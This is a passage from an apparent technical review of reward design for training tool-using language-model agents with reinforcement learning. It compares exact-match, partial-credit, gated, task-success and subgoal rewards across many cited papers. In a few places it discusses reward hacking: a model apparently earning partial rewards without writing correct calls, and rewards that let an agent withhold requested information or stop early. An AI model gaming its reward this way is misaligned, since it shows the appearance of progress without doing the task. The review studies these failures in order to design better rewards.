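Qian and colleagues conclude that coarse rewards give the policy too sparse a signal. An all-or-nothing reward lowered accuracy by 9.5 points for the smallest Qwen model and by 8.2 for Llama, but by only 1.6 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. That last drop could be noise, because the paper reports no variation between training runs. Llama became worse at writing calls, and its accuracy on one set of basic questions fell from 74.38 to 52.00 per cent. The smallest Qwen model wrote calls for those questions almost as well as before, but lost most of its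 ability to recognise when no available tool fits the request.

The paper's abstract extends this conclusion to rewards for a matching final answer. The experiment doesn't test that, because even its coarsest reward checks the calls in a single step against a reference. The experiment shows that partial credit can help when the policy is learning to write a call, but not whether the calls need their own reward when a task has a reliable final check.

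### Partial credit against an exact match

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, found the opposite with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their Tool-N1 models receive a reward of 1 if the reasoning is in the required tags and the call matches the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the model averaged 84.82 per cent on the single-turn parts of BFCL. Giving 0.2 for correct tags alone lowered the average to 83.74, and giving a further 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58. On the questions based on real user requests, the model trained with the exact-match reward scored 80.38 per cent, and the one trained with both partial rewards scored 76.61.

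The paper attributes the difference to reward hacking, suggesting that the model learned to earn partial rewards without getting the whole call right. This is plausible because, when no response in the group is correct, GRPO can give a reward difference of 0.2 as much weight as a real success. But the paper gives no examples of this behaviour, so the explanation remains a guess.

In *ToolSample*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ToolRL and Tool-N1 on the same 7-billion-parameter base model and averaged five runs. ToolRL scored 56.96 per cent on BFCL overall, and Tool-N1 scored 53.91. On API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark, ToolRL scored 61.81 per cent and Tool-N1 scored 60.47. These results favour ToolRL's partial credit, though the methods also use different prompts and originally came with different training data.

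The policy's starting success rate may explain part of the disagreement. As with code tests, partial credit matters most when no response in a group is fully correct. ToolRL samples only four responses per prompt, so at a success rate of 0.3 all four fail 24 per cent of the time. Tool-N1's base model already answered most of the benchmark questions correctly before training. Tool-N1's partial rewards were also fixed amounts for format and tool name, with nothing for getting more of the arguments right, whereas ToolRL's score rises as the call approaches the reference. Training models of several sizes with both rewards on the same data would help settle the matter.

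Finer rewards don't prevent wasted groups for long. Feng and colleagues found that by the middle of ToolRL training, many prompts had almost no variation in reward, especially for parameter names and values. They therefore changed the reward weights during training, emphasising format first, then tool and parameter names, and finally parameter values. This raised BFCL accuracy from 56.96 to 59.95 per cent.

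Discarding uninformative groups, the usual remedy, failed when Feng and colleagues applied it from the start of training. ToolRL with DAPO scored 47.35 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 47.68. They suggest that formatting mistakes early in training cause the filter to reject most of the data before the policy has learned the format. Training with their own filter failed in the same way without a warm-up period, but reached about 60 per cent with one.

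### Learning the syntax before the task

*RODS* separates these goals into stages. In the first, the policy trains on 100 basic tasks, and the reward depends only on whether its calls work. Each turn receives a code: −3 for a formatting error, −2 for a call that breaks the tool's schema, −1 for a well-formed call that fails to execute, and 0 or 1 for a valid execution.

The codes suggest penalties of different sizes, but the printed formulas only count how often each code occurs. With N turns, and n₋₁, n₋₂ and n₋₃ as the counts of the three kinds of error, they are

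- format score = (N − n₋₃) / N
- tool score = n₋₁ / (n₋₁ + n₋₂)
- reward = format score + tool score, or 0 if n₋₁ + n₋₂ = 0.

An attempt with one formatting error, two schema errors, three failed executions and four valid calls would score 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. If all ten calls ran correctly, n₋₁ + n₋₂ would be 0 and so would the reward. If all ten were well formed but failed to execute, the reward would be 2, the maximum. The formula almost certainly contains a slip, since according to the text, the zero case tests whether the agent attempted any call. Counting successful calls along with n₋₁ would be consistent with that explanation, and the tool score would then be the share of calls that fit the schema. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the code before copying the formula.

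The later stages reward progress through the task. *RODS* formally defines the problem with a single 0-or-1 reward, but its training runs use the fraction of user instructions that the agent resolves, so an agent that resolves three of four gets 0.75. An instruction counts as resolved only if the environment ends in the right state and the execution check passes.

With this schedule and a fixed set of 400 tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 22.13 to 50.00 per cent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Generating new tasks near the limit of the model's ability raised this to 56.00 per cent. All the trained models in the comparison went through the same three stages, so the results don't show how much the syntax stage contributed. In one ablation, a 0-or-1 score replaced the fraction only for choosing which tasks to expand. Performance fell by 3.25 points, but this is little evidence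 about which reward trains better.

### When training destroys the call format

A policy that can already write valid calls may lose that ability during training. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn BFCL tasks. An attempt earned 1 if the final state of the environment matched the reference and the agent's calls passed a comparison with a minimal reference path, and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.5 per cent to zero, and that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

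The failure began with *control tokens*, the special markers that open and close a tool call or end the model's turn. Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs into four states: healthy calls, healthy replies in ordinary language, text polluted with stray markers, and collapsed output. The smaller model at first kept calls and replies separate, but as training continued, the probability of certain markers rose sharply and fragments of calls appeared inside ordinary replies. Eventually the model produced little except the marker that opens a call, immediately followed by the marker that ends the turn.

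To find out whether the model had lost the skill itself, the researchers tested it on another benchmark, ACEBench, in two formats. In the format used for training, the collapsed model scored 0, against 31.6 per cent for the untrained model. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75, against 26.00. The model could therefore still choose tools and fill in arguments when the prompt didn't require the damaged markers. This is good evidence that basic, mostly single-step skills survived, but both models scored 0 on the multi-turn questions in ACEBench's own format, so the test cannot show whether any longer-range skill did.

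Hao and colleagues then tried several ways of adding correct examples to the training. Average accuracy on the multi-turn tasks was:

| Training | 1.5B model (%) | 1.7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 1.5 |
| supervised fine-tuning alone | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO with one of eight attempts replaced by a reference solution | 1.5 | 0 |
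| GRPO with hints during two of eight attempts | 0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO alternating with fine-tuning on tasks where every attempt failed | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| the same, plus written analyses of the model's mistakes | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Alternating the two kinds of training worked for both models, while mixing reference solutions or hints into the GRPO groups did not. Most of the improvement over the untrained models seems to come from the correct examples. Fine-tuning alone reached 16.75 and 20.0 per cent, and the simpler alternating method added only 3.25 points to each. These scores come from the final checkpoint. With fine-tuning followed by GRPO, the larger model improved for a while before it collapsed, so an earlier checkpoint would have scored higher. The researchers attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the prompts in the two phases, which handled the model's reasoning markers differently.

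The repairs made the models more dependent on the training format. On ACEBench in its own format, the models trained with the two alternating methods scored 8.75 and 12.0 per cent, compared with 26.00 for the untrained model and 0 for the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

None of these runs changed the reward, so they don't show whether a separate format check would have prevented the collapse, but there is some reason to think it might have helped. If the smaller model had a 3.5 per cent chance of success on every task, all eight attempts would fail about 75 per cent of the time. Few updates would be useful, and the model would get no direct reward for keeping the markers in order. ToolRL trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with a format reward and partial credit, and its BFCL accuracy rose from 19.41 to 46.20 per cent. But ToolRL's exercises were single steps, which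 are much easier to learn from than attempts of up to 30 turns.

### More than one correct call

The main objection to reference matching is that a request often has many valid solutions. An agent can search before or after checking a calendar, or use one broad query instead of two narrow ones. A matcher that accepts only the recorded solution produces false negatives, as strict mathematics checkers do.

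Hao and colleagues' appendix contains an example of this. The user asks the agent to publish a post with the hashtag #TravelDiaries and then retweet it. The reference call for the post omits the hashtag, and the reference retweet has no arguments. In the recorded attempt, the agent retweeted successfully by giving the post's ID. ToolRL's formula would give that retweet a correctness reward of 0 instead of 3, because its one parameter isn't in the reference. An agent that followed the user's instruction by adding the hashtag as a separate parameter of the post would earn 2 instead of 3. Tool-N1's exact match would give both calls 0.

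Several measures can reduce the risk that matching penalises a valid call. Zhang and colleagues point out that Tool-N1 compares parsed calls instead of strings, so argument order doesn't matter. ToolRL pairs the policy's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest score, and it gives partial credit to near-equivalent calls. Cutting dialogues into single steps also helps, because a fixed history leaves fewer reasonable next calls. None of these measures accounts for a different tool or plan that would work equally well.

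A more practical defence is that learning one valid way to do a task may be enough. Qian and colleagues tested their models on Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts, giving the models a web search tool and scoring only the final answer. Accuracy rose from 69.6 to 72.0 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 20.8 to 44.0 for the smallest one. Practice in matching reference calls therefore carried over to a task without them, although the gain for the strongest model was small.

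The alternative is to check what the calls achieved. The state check in Hao and colleagues' reward accepts any sequence of calls that leaves the environment in the correct state. It cannot verify a request for a share price or a weather report, because lookups do not change the state, so BFCL also compares the calls with a reference path. The reward requires both checks to pass, so an unusual but valid sequence of calls can still fail.

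*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward based on a list of criteria for each task. The agent earns the share of required criteria it meets, minus a deduction for content it was told to avoid. If it causes a side effect nobody requested, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25, where c appears to be the share of criteria met. So an agent that completes the whole task but also changes something it shouldn't earns 0, no more than if it had done nothing. This reward leaves the agent free to choose its calls, but someone has to specify what should and shouldn't change in every task.

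## Tool use: combining call checks with task success

A check on an agent's tool calls can disagree with a check on the finished task. An agent can make ten valid calls and still cancel the wrong order, or cancel the right order after two failed calls. A designer who uses both checks therefore has to decide how much to reward valid calls when the task fails.

### Adding the scores together

The simplest method is a weighted sum. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, built 85 simulated services with 842 tools, in areas such as travel, finance and office work, and generated tasks that require an agent to use them. Their reward for an attempt is

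R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agent's calls match a reference sequence. R_state compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces, and P_length penalises long sequences of calls. The designer chooses the weights α and γ.

The first two terms compensate for each other's weaknesses. The sequence match detects a skipped lookup, which a state check misses. The state score limits how much reward is lost when the match rejects a valid alternative, such as two independent lookups in the opposite order. Xu and colleagues also mark arguments whose values don't matter, such as a limit on the number of search results, presumably so that the matcher can ignore them.

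The weakness of a sum is that it lets one kind of success make up for the lack of the other, at a rate set by α. Suppose α is 0.5 and the state score is 0 or 1. Before the length penalty, an agent that reaches the right final state through entirely different calls earns 0.5, while an agent that reproduces nine tenths of the reference sequence but changes the wrong record earns 0.45. If the first agent also made a few more calls, the length penalty could reduce its reward below the second agent's, even though only the first completed the task.

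Xu and colleagues tried five values of α from 0 to 1 and got the highest peak BFCL accuracy, 41.38 per cent, at 0.5. Using either term alone did worse. That figure equals the multi-turn score of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, so the ablation probably used that model, which scored 33.50 before training. Peak accuracy is a generous measure because it is the score of whichever checkpoint in each run did best on the benchmark itself.

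In the full recipe, most of the same model's multi-turn gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised its score from 33.50 to 44.25. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.50. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations with a simulated user, the average was 25.25 after fine-tuning and 30.13 after reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-Bench score from 32.33 to 29.08, possibly because the reinforcement learning stage had no simulated user.

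### Ending the attempt at the first malformed call

A gate gives no reward for good calls, so the designer doesn't have to set their value relative to task success. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate in Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 synthetic environments with an average of 35 tools each. A program checks every step as the agent takes it, and the first violation ends the attempt with a reward of −1. An attempt that runs to its normal end earns 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

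Besides correct syntax, the rules require the agent to write some reasoning before each call, use only tools that exist and supply arguments that fit the schema. The agent must request the list of tools exactly once, as its first call, and a multi-turn attempt must include at least one other successful call. A server error also ends the attempt, but with a reward of 0 because the agent may not be at fault.

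Under GRPO, while malformed calls are common, the gate mostly trains the model to format calls correctly. Wang and colleagues sample 16 attempts per task. If four end in a malformed call and the other twelve are well-formed but fail the task, the mean reward is −0.25. The well-formed failures then have an advantage of +0.58 and the malformed ones −1.73, so training makes well-formed failure more likely. If one of the twelve succeeds instead, it has an advantage of +2.25, while the eleven remaining well-formed failures have +0.36 each, or 3.92 in total. Once the malformed calls disappear, failures no longer get a positive advantage, and the reward depends on the task alone.

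It is less clear how the penalty affects earlier steps. Wang and colleagues define the reward step by step, with −1 for the malformed call and 0 for the valid ones before it, but their training objective gives the whole attempt one advantage. If the tenth call were malformed, the objective as printed would also lower the probability of the nine valid calls before it.

Without the format reward, the rate of format errors stayed above 20 per cent even after 50 updates, and task completion levelled off below 40 per cent. With it, errors quickly fell to a low level and the average attempt took about 27 per cent less time. This is good evidence that the gate helps when the policy starts with an unfamiliar interface. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the early stop, so stopping the attempt with a reward of 0 might have been enough.

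The gate can also make a model worse at recognising when not to call a tool. On BFCL requests that no available tool can satisfy, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.42 to 70.80 per cent, although the other two sizes barely changed. Wang and colleagues think the format reward is the likely cause, since it always encourages tool use and penalises refusals. Under their rules, an agent that declines a request without first listing the tools has made a format error.

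Overall BFCL accuracy for that model still rose from 53.83 to 65.94 per cent, but much of the gain may come from learning the interface. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, the agent has to list the tools with one command and call them through another, and the untrained model scored only about 59 per cent on single-turn tasks. When Xu and colleagues tested the same two models in their own set-up, the untrained model scored 84.31 on single-turn tasks and the trained one 84.80. Both teams found a gain of only about one point on multi-turn tasks. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival system, yet for the 4-billion-parameter model they measured a multi-turn gain of 7.25 points with Agent World Model, where Wang and colleagues had measured a small loss.

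### Who decides that the task succeeded

A gate's usefulness is limited by the quality of the task score it is combined with. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 makes the final judgement after reading the record of the attempt and the output of a program that compares the database before and after the attempt.

Two cases show why Wang and colleagues use both a program and a judge. In one, an error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. The calls succeeded, so a judge reading only the record could have accepted the result, but the program showed that the original event hadn't changed. In the other, the agent tried to create a routine and the database ended in its original state. A strict program would have reported failure, but the record showed that the request had been met.

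The 8-billion-parameter model reached 55.46 per cent on BFCL with the judge alone, 60.00 with the program alone and 65.94 with both. The program-only version also dropped the 0.1 for partial completion, so better judgement may not account for all of the gain from 60.00 to 65.94. The judge costs about $1.80 per update of up to 1,024 attempts. It is not fully consistent. When GPT-5.1 judged 100 attempts five times each, its verdict on whether the task was complete varied for 9.2 per cent of them.

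### Partial credit for failed attempts only

When most attempts fail, neither the gate nor the task score distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The Agents-A1 Team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2026), in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, adds that distinction without changing how successes rank against each other. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Agents-A1, partly by first training specialist models and then having it learn from them. The specialist in tool use receives two scores. The outcome score is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. The process score is the share of a list of criteria that the attempt meets, as judged by a language model. The advantage of attempt i is

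Aᵢ = Aᵢ(outcome) + 0.5 × Aᵢ(process) if the attempt failed

Aᵢ = Aᵢ(outcome) if it succeeded

The program normalises the outcome score over the whole group and the process score over the failures alone.

The team justifies this asymmetry as a way to avoid double counting. A successful attempt already meets every criterion, so a process score would reward it twice for the same thing. Among failures, the process score adds information because some attempts came much closer to success than others.

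In an example with eight attempts, two succeed, three fail after meeting 80 per cent of the criteria and three fail after meeting 20 per cent. The last column below shows the result if the program normalised the process score over all eight attempts and added half of the normalised score to each attempt.

| Attempts | Outcome only | Process score for failures only | Process score for all |
|---|---|---|---|
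| 2 successes | +1.73 | +1.73 | +2.29 |
| 3 near misses | −0.58 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| 3 distant failures | −0.58 | −1.08 | −1.21 |

With the asymmetric rule, training barely changes the probability of near misses and sharply lowers that of distant failures. However, if the failures split evenly into near and distant ones, the near misses still have a positive advantage, even though they failed, whenever fewer than one attempt in five succeeds. If all eight attempts fail, the process score supplies the entire update. That is useful on hard tasks, but it also means that the policy learns most from the language model's judgement when there are few real successes to correct it.

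The double-counting argument depends on the criteria being complete and the judge being accurate. If a successful attempt can miss a criterion, for instance by taking an unexpected route, it would get a lower process score than other successes. The team's rule ignores that difference, which is probably wise, since counting it would penalise an agent for succeeding in a different way.

There is little evidence for the rule itself. The team trained on only 64 hard tasks, chosen because the model often came close and failed, and reused them many times. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the specialist scored 82.50 on τ²-Bench, against 32.53 for the starting model in the team's own tests. But the starting model's official score is 81.2, a discrepancy the team suspects comes from differences in benchmark versions and evaluation environments. The true gain could therefore be anywhere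 from about 1 point to 50. The rise from 26.00 to 44.16 on VitaBench, another benchmark with simulated customers, is more credible. Neither result separates the effects of the process score and fine-tuning.

### Different rewards for different prompts

*Klear-AgentForge* (Klear Team, Kuaishou Technology, 2025) scores each attempt on either task success or a call check, not both. For most prompts, the agent works through the whole task and earns 1 if its format is correct and the final database or a set of tests shows that the task is complete. For prompts with a single known sequence of correct calls, the agent receives the history so far and writes only the next response. It earns 1 if every field of the call matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

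Each attempt is scored on either its calls or task success, so the agent can't trade one against the other within an attempt. The objection that exact matching rejects valid alternatives is also much weaker, provided that the team has correctly identified the prompts with only one right sequence. The step exercises give frequent feedback while most full attempts still fail. The full attempts teach the agent to continue from its own earlier mistakes, which a correct history never contains. Qian and colleagues trained their models only on step exercises, and the models' multi-turn scores stayed low.

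The final Klear model, which started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved from 54.8 to 56.7 per cent on the retail part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent on the airline part. The team trained separate models for tool use and for two kinds of programming, then merged their weights, so the final scores reflect the merger as well as the rewards. The contribution of the step exercises is unknown because no run used only one of the two rewards.

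### Charging for calls

None of these methods except the weighted sum makes an unnecessary call costly. The research group Beike Language and Intelligence (2026), in *ASTRA*, builds economy into the main reward. Each training task consists of n subtasks with known answers. If the agent solves s of them in c calls, its recall is s/n and its precision is s/c, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, known as the F1 score, which simplifies to

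reward = 2s / (n + c)

Suppose an agent solves three of four subtasks. With six calls, recall is 0.75, precision is 0.5 and the reward is 6/10 = 0.6. With three calls, precision is 1 and the reward is 6/7, or about 0.86.

The formula shows why the reward needs both recall and precision. Recall alone doesn't penalize extra calls, so the agent can try every tool without losing reward. Precision alone gives full marks for solving one easy subtask with one call and stopping. *ASTRA* reports that in its ablation, the number of turns exploded under recall alone, the agent became too cautious under precision alone, and both training runs collapsed.

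The combined reward can still favour stopping before the task is complete. An agent that has solved three of four subtasks in three calls has a reward of 0.86. Solving the last subtask raises the reward to 0.89 if it takes two more calls, but lowers it to 0.8 if it takes three. With n subtasks in total, s solved so far and c calls made so far, solving one more subtask in k calls raises the reward only if k is less than (n + c)/s. The reward includes no bonus for completing the task, so an agent that solves all four subtasks in ten calls receives 0.57, well below the 0.86 for stopping after three calls.

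This matters less in the environments the group built for training. The group generates a tool for each subtask and confirms that a suitable call returns the known answer, so one call per subtask is a reasonable target. On a real website, an agent may need several searches before it learns what to search for, and the same formula would penalize them.

After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with this reward, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 44.50 to 58.13 per cent, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 49.63 to 64.25. The models gained about 10 to 17 points on the two parts of τ²-Bench that the group used. The group also added irrelevant tools to each training task to make the agent pick the right ones, so the reward was one of several changes.

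*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* describes a gentler penalty on calls for Agents-A1's web-search specialist. The penalty for extra search rounds starts only after a fixed number and grows with each additional round. Repeating a query or page visit also adds a small penalty, up to a maximum per attempt. The main reward still depends on whether the final answer is correct. This leaves room for exploration, but the designer has to guess how many rounds a question should need.

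### The case for rewarding success alone

*MUA-RL* leaves out all of these additions and rewards agents only for completing the task. The agents talk to a customer simulated by GPT-4o and use tools to change a real database.

A reward for task success lets the agent choose its own sequence of calls and gives it no syntax score to exploit. This freedom matters most in conversation, where a customer may reveal a condition late or change the request. No reference sequence written in advance can allow for every such change. An agent may also need to make calls that fail. Looking up an order under the wrong name and reading the error can be a sensible step, but a reward for the share of successful calls discourages it. The researchers worry that complex rewards make models less willing to experiment in this way.

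The training set had only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with eight attempts per task and at most 30 turns per attempt. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | 67.3 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 45.4 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 28.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 28.4 |
| ACEBench, agent tasks | 82.5 |

The researchers describe these results as equal to or better than those of larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with extended reasoning turned off. The training set's two domains, retail and airline, also appear in modified form in τ²-Bench, so those two scores measure transfer less well than the other three. The BFCL score is lower than the 64.25 in *ASTRA*, but this is not good evidence against the reward, because ASTRA's models reason at length before acting and the untrained 32-billion-parameter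 model already scored 49.63 in that group's tests.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 examples of tool use to teach them the basics of calling tools. This teaching came from examples instead of rewards, but it still weakens the claim that success alone was enough. It also probably explains much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen models and found that format errors persisted unless they were penalised.

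The researchers also dropped a requirement for success. The original benchmark sometimes requires the agent to tell the customer a particular fact, such as how many items are in stock, but they found that this got in the way of learning to use the tools correctly. The change supports their preference for simple rewards, but it means an agent could update the right record, withhold the information the customer asked for and still earn a reward of 1.

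The ablation in *EnvFactory* comes closest to testing the opposite view, since its reward with α = 0 scores only the final state and the length of the call sequence. That reward did worse than an equal mix of state and call matching. But a final-state score doesn't capture requests for information, and a success reward that could check the agent's answers wouldn't have that weakness. The result shows that Xu and colleagues needed a second signal in their environments, but not whether a better success check could have supplied it.

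Search tasks with known answers avoid the problem. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to use a search engine while they reason, and rewards only the final answer. A search changes no database, but the answer shows whether the agent found what it needed. The agent loses no reward for a wrong query if a later one succeeds, and the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which queries are good.

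### Matching the reward to the environment

Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on how often the policy makes malformed calls at the start of training. Suppose a task takes 20 calls and each has the same independent chance of being malformed. At 0.5 per cent per call, about 10 per cent of attempts contain a malformed call, so a gate rarely acts and a success reward has nearly the same effect. At 5 per cent, 64 per cent of attempts contain one, so a gate saves much computing time and still lets some attempts finish. At 20 per cent, about 99 per cent of attempts end early, and in about 83 per cent of groups all 16 attempts receive −1, which produces no update. A policy this unreliable needs fine-tuning on correct examples, or single-step exercises like the Klear Team's, before a gate can help.

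If a program can check everything the user asked for, in the final database or in the answer, rewarding task success alone is the natural starting point. Adding the asymmetric process score is reasonable when successes are rare and someone can write good criteria for partial progress. When many requests only look things up and have no known answer, the final state isn't enough to judge success, so the designer needs a reference sequence, as in EnvFactory, or a judge that reads the whole attempt. Reference sequences are safest for prompts with only one sensible way to proceed.

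The time or money a call takes matters most once the agent can already do the task. Penalizing quick, cheap, harmless lookups mainly teaches the agent to give up early, while a slow or paid service may justify a penalty after a set number of unpenalized calls. The number of calls is a poor basis for a penalty when their consequences differ. ASTRA's formula penalizes a redundant weather lookup as much as a refund sent to the wrong customer, so an agent that can send refunds also needs a check on what it changed.

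## Multi-turn tasks: rewarding subgoals and partial progress

On a fifty-turn task, a policy may fail every attempt in a group but get much further in some than in others. For example, an agent asked to change a delivery date may find the order and open the right form, then save the wrong date. A *subgoal* is an intermediate condition, such as having the order open, that a program or judge can recognise before the task ends. Designers who reward subgoals assume a particular way of completing the task, and the policy may find another.

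### Who decides what counts as progress

| Source of the signal | Who defines the subgoals | What happens when a valid solution skips one |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones built into a simulator | the simulator's author, or the program that generates each task | the agent loses the points, unless the rules make the step unavoidable |
| Tests | whoever wrote the test suite | usually nothing, because tests check the result and ignore the route |
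| A checklist applied by a model | a person or a language model, often working from a recorded solution | it depends on the wording of the item and on the judge |
| A reference chain of actions | whoever recorded the solution | the agent loses credit for every action it left out |

An agent cannot skip a subgoal when each step makes the next one possible. In one game from TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, the player has to take a keycard from a case, unlock a chest with it, open the chest and take a calendar. The player cannot get the calendar without completing the first three steps. On websites, an agent can often skip steps because it can reach the same page through a menu, a search box or a direct address.

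Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how often web agents succeed without completing every subgoal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the subgoals for each task and checked which ones the agent had completed. About 40 per cent of successful attempts missed at least one subgoal, although some of these misses may be the checker's mistakes. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 21 per cent still failed the task. The share of subgoals completed was a better guide to success than whether all of them were completed. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the larger share about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

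Their training method, MiRA, therefore treats subgoals as evidence of progress instead of requirements. It labels every step of a successful attempt with a progress value, interpolating linearly between completed subgoals. If the agent completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, the labels are 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4, rising to 1 at the end of the attempt. A network learns to predict these labels, and each step earns a bonus proportional to the rise in predicted progress. An agent that advances and then falls back loses the bonus. On 165 web tasks, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 43.0 per cent with MiRA and 35.1 per cent with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only final success, a difference of 13 tasks.

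Another response to shortcuts is to let the milestones change. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate Android phones. After the agent first succeeds at a task, a language model extracts milestones from that attempt, such as "search button clicked", and it revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A program compares each action only with the next milestone. An agent that skips the second of five milestones therefore gets no milestone credit for the last three until the model revises the list, though it still receives the reward for success.

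With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results on the AndroidWorld benchmark were:

| Reward | Success (%) | Tasks solved out of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 32.8 | 38 |
| final outcome only | 39.7 | 46 |
| process reward | 36.2 | 42 |
| fixed milestones written by people | 41.4 | 48 |
| milestones that adapt | 44.0 | 51 |

With adaptation, the agent completed three more tasks here, and three more with a smaller model. The method also has no milestones for tasks the agent has never completed, the tasks for which partial credit would be most useful.

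*HIPIF* (2026) gives no reward for reaching milestones. The agent proposes its own subgoals, and simple rules penalise only steps that the environment's feedback clearly shows to be errors, such as repeating an action under the same subgoal and getting the same observation again. These rules don't penalise valid shortcuts, but they also give an agent that nearly finishes no more credit than one that wanders about without repeating itself.

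### Rewarding more often in a text adventure

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested how the frequency of rewards affects training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 TextWorld episodes, using the simulator's built-in reward function at three densities, and tested it on 100 unseen games. They used PPO and RLOO, which has no critic and compares each attempt's score with the average of the other attempts at the same task. The untrained model won 29 per cent of games.

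| Reward setting | Average steps per reward | PPO (% won) | RLOO (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | 10.22 | 41 | 35 |
| medium | 2.89 | 29 | 55 |
| dense | 1.17 | 58 | 55 |

The paper concludes that dense rewards improve performance and that the best density depends on the algorithm. The densest setting beat the sparse one under both algorithms, but under PPO the medium setting did worse than the sparse one and no better than the untrained model. The paper offers no specific explanation for this. With 100 test games, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 12-point drop from sparse to medium is a little under two standard errors of the difference. The paper also gives only one result per setting, and results can vary a good deal between reinforcement learning runs. The drop may be noise, but the table still gives little support for a rule that every extra reward helps.

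RLOO usually gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as GRPO does, which may explain why its two results were equal. If Wang and Ammanabrolu used it this way, the intermediate rewards acted as partial credit for unfinished games, and their timing made no difference. Once the score distinguished nearly finished games from those far from finished, rewarding almost every step would add little. PPO's updates can also depend on when rewards arrive, so its results mix the effects of partial credit and timing.

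### Partial credit for tests passed

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the grading. Wang and Ammanabrolu used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-Gym, a collection of repairs to real software projects, with 90 tasks for training and 25 for evaluation. They compared four rewards:

| Reward | Reported score (%) |
|---|---|
| untrained model | 4 |
| 1 if the whole test suite passes, otherwise 0 | 4.2 |
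| share of tests passed | 22 |
| progress judged by CodeRM-8B, a model that writes tests | 7.2 |
| progress judged by GPT-4.1 in the same way | 9.3 |

The test ratio is a graded outcome reward, like the share of resolved instructions in *RODS*, although the paper calls it dense. The tests score the finished repair, and GRPO gives the turn that fixed the bug the same credit as a turn that listed a directory. The increase from 4.2 to 22 is therefore evidence for grading the result more finely, but not for rewarding individual steps.

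The all-or-nothing reward had little chance of working. GRPO sampled four attempts per task, so if the policy fully repairs at most 4 per cent of programs, all four attempts fail in at least 85 per cent of groups. Fifteen passes through 90 tasks make 1,350 groups, and only about 200 of them would produce an update at that success rate.

It is less clear how much better the repairs became. The results table labels its figures "success rate", but the paper's set-up description says that SWE-Gym scores are the ratio of tests passed. The four trained scores also suggest a test ratio, because none is a multiple of 4 per cent, as a success rate from a single evaluation on 25 tasks would have to be. Unless the figures are averages over repeated evaluations, which the paper does not mention, the test-ratio reward had an advantage because the scores measure the same quantity it rewards. A score of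 22 per cent could then mean five complete repairs and part of a sixth, or it could mean that the agent passed about a fifth of the tests on every task and completed no repairs.

Partial credit also requires an agent that can complete part of the task. When Wang and Ammanabrolu limited the agent to 10 tool calls, with a correspondingly short context, GRPO left the score at 3 per cent. The score rose to 18 per cent with 25 calls and 22 per cent with 40, apparently under the same test-ratio reward.

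The two model judges wrote their own tests rather than only reading the code and giving an opinion, and the reward depended on those tests. The comparison is therefore between the project's real tests and a model's substitutes for them. A judge that misidentifies the bug will write tests for the wrong behaviour, and training will push the policy to satisfy them. Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend execution-based tests over model judges, which is sensible wherever such tests exist. The evidence for the size of the gap is thin, though, because 12.7 points on 25 tasks is about three repairs.

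### Many criteria, one score

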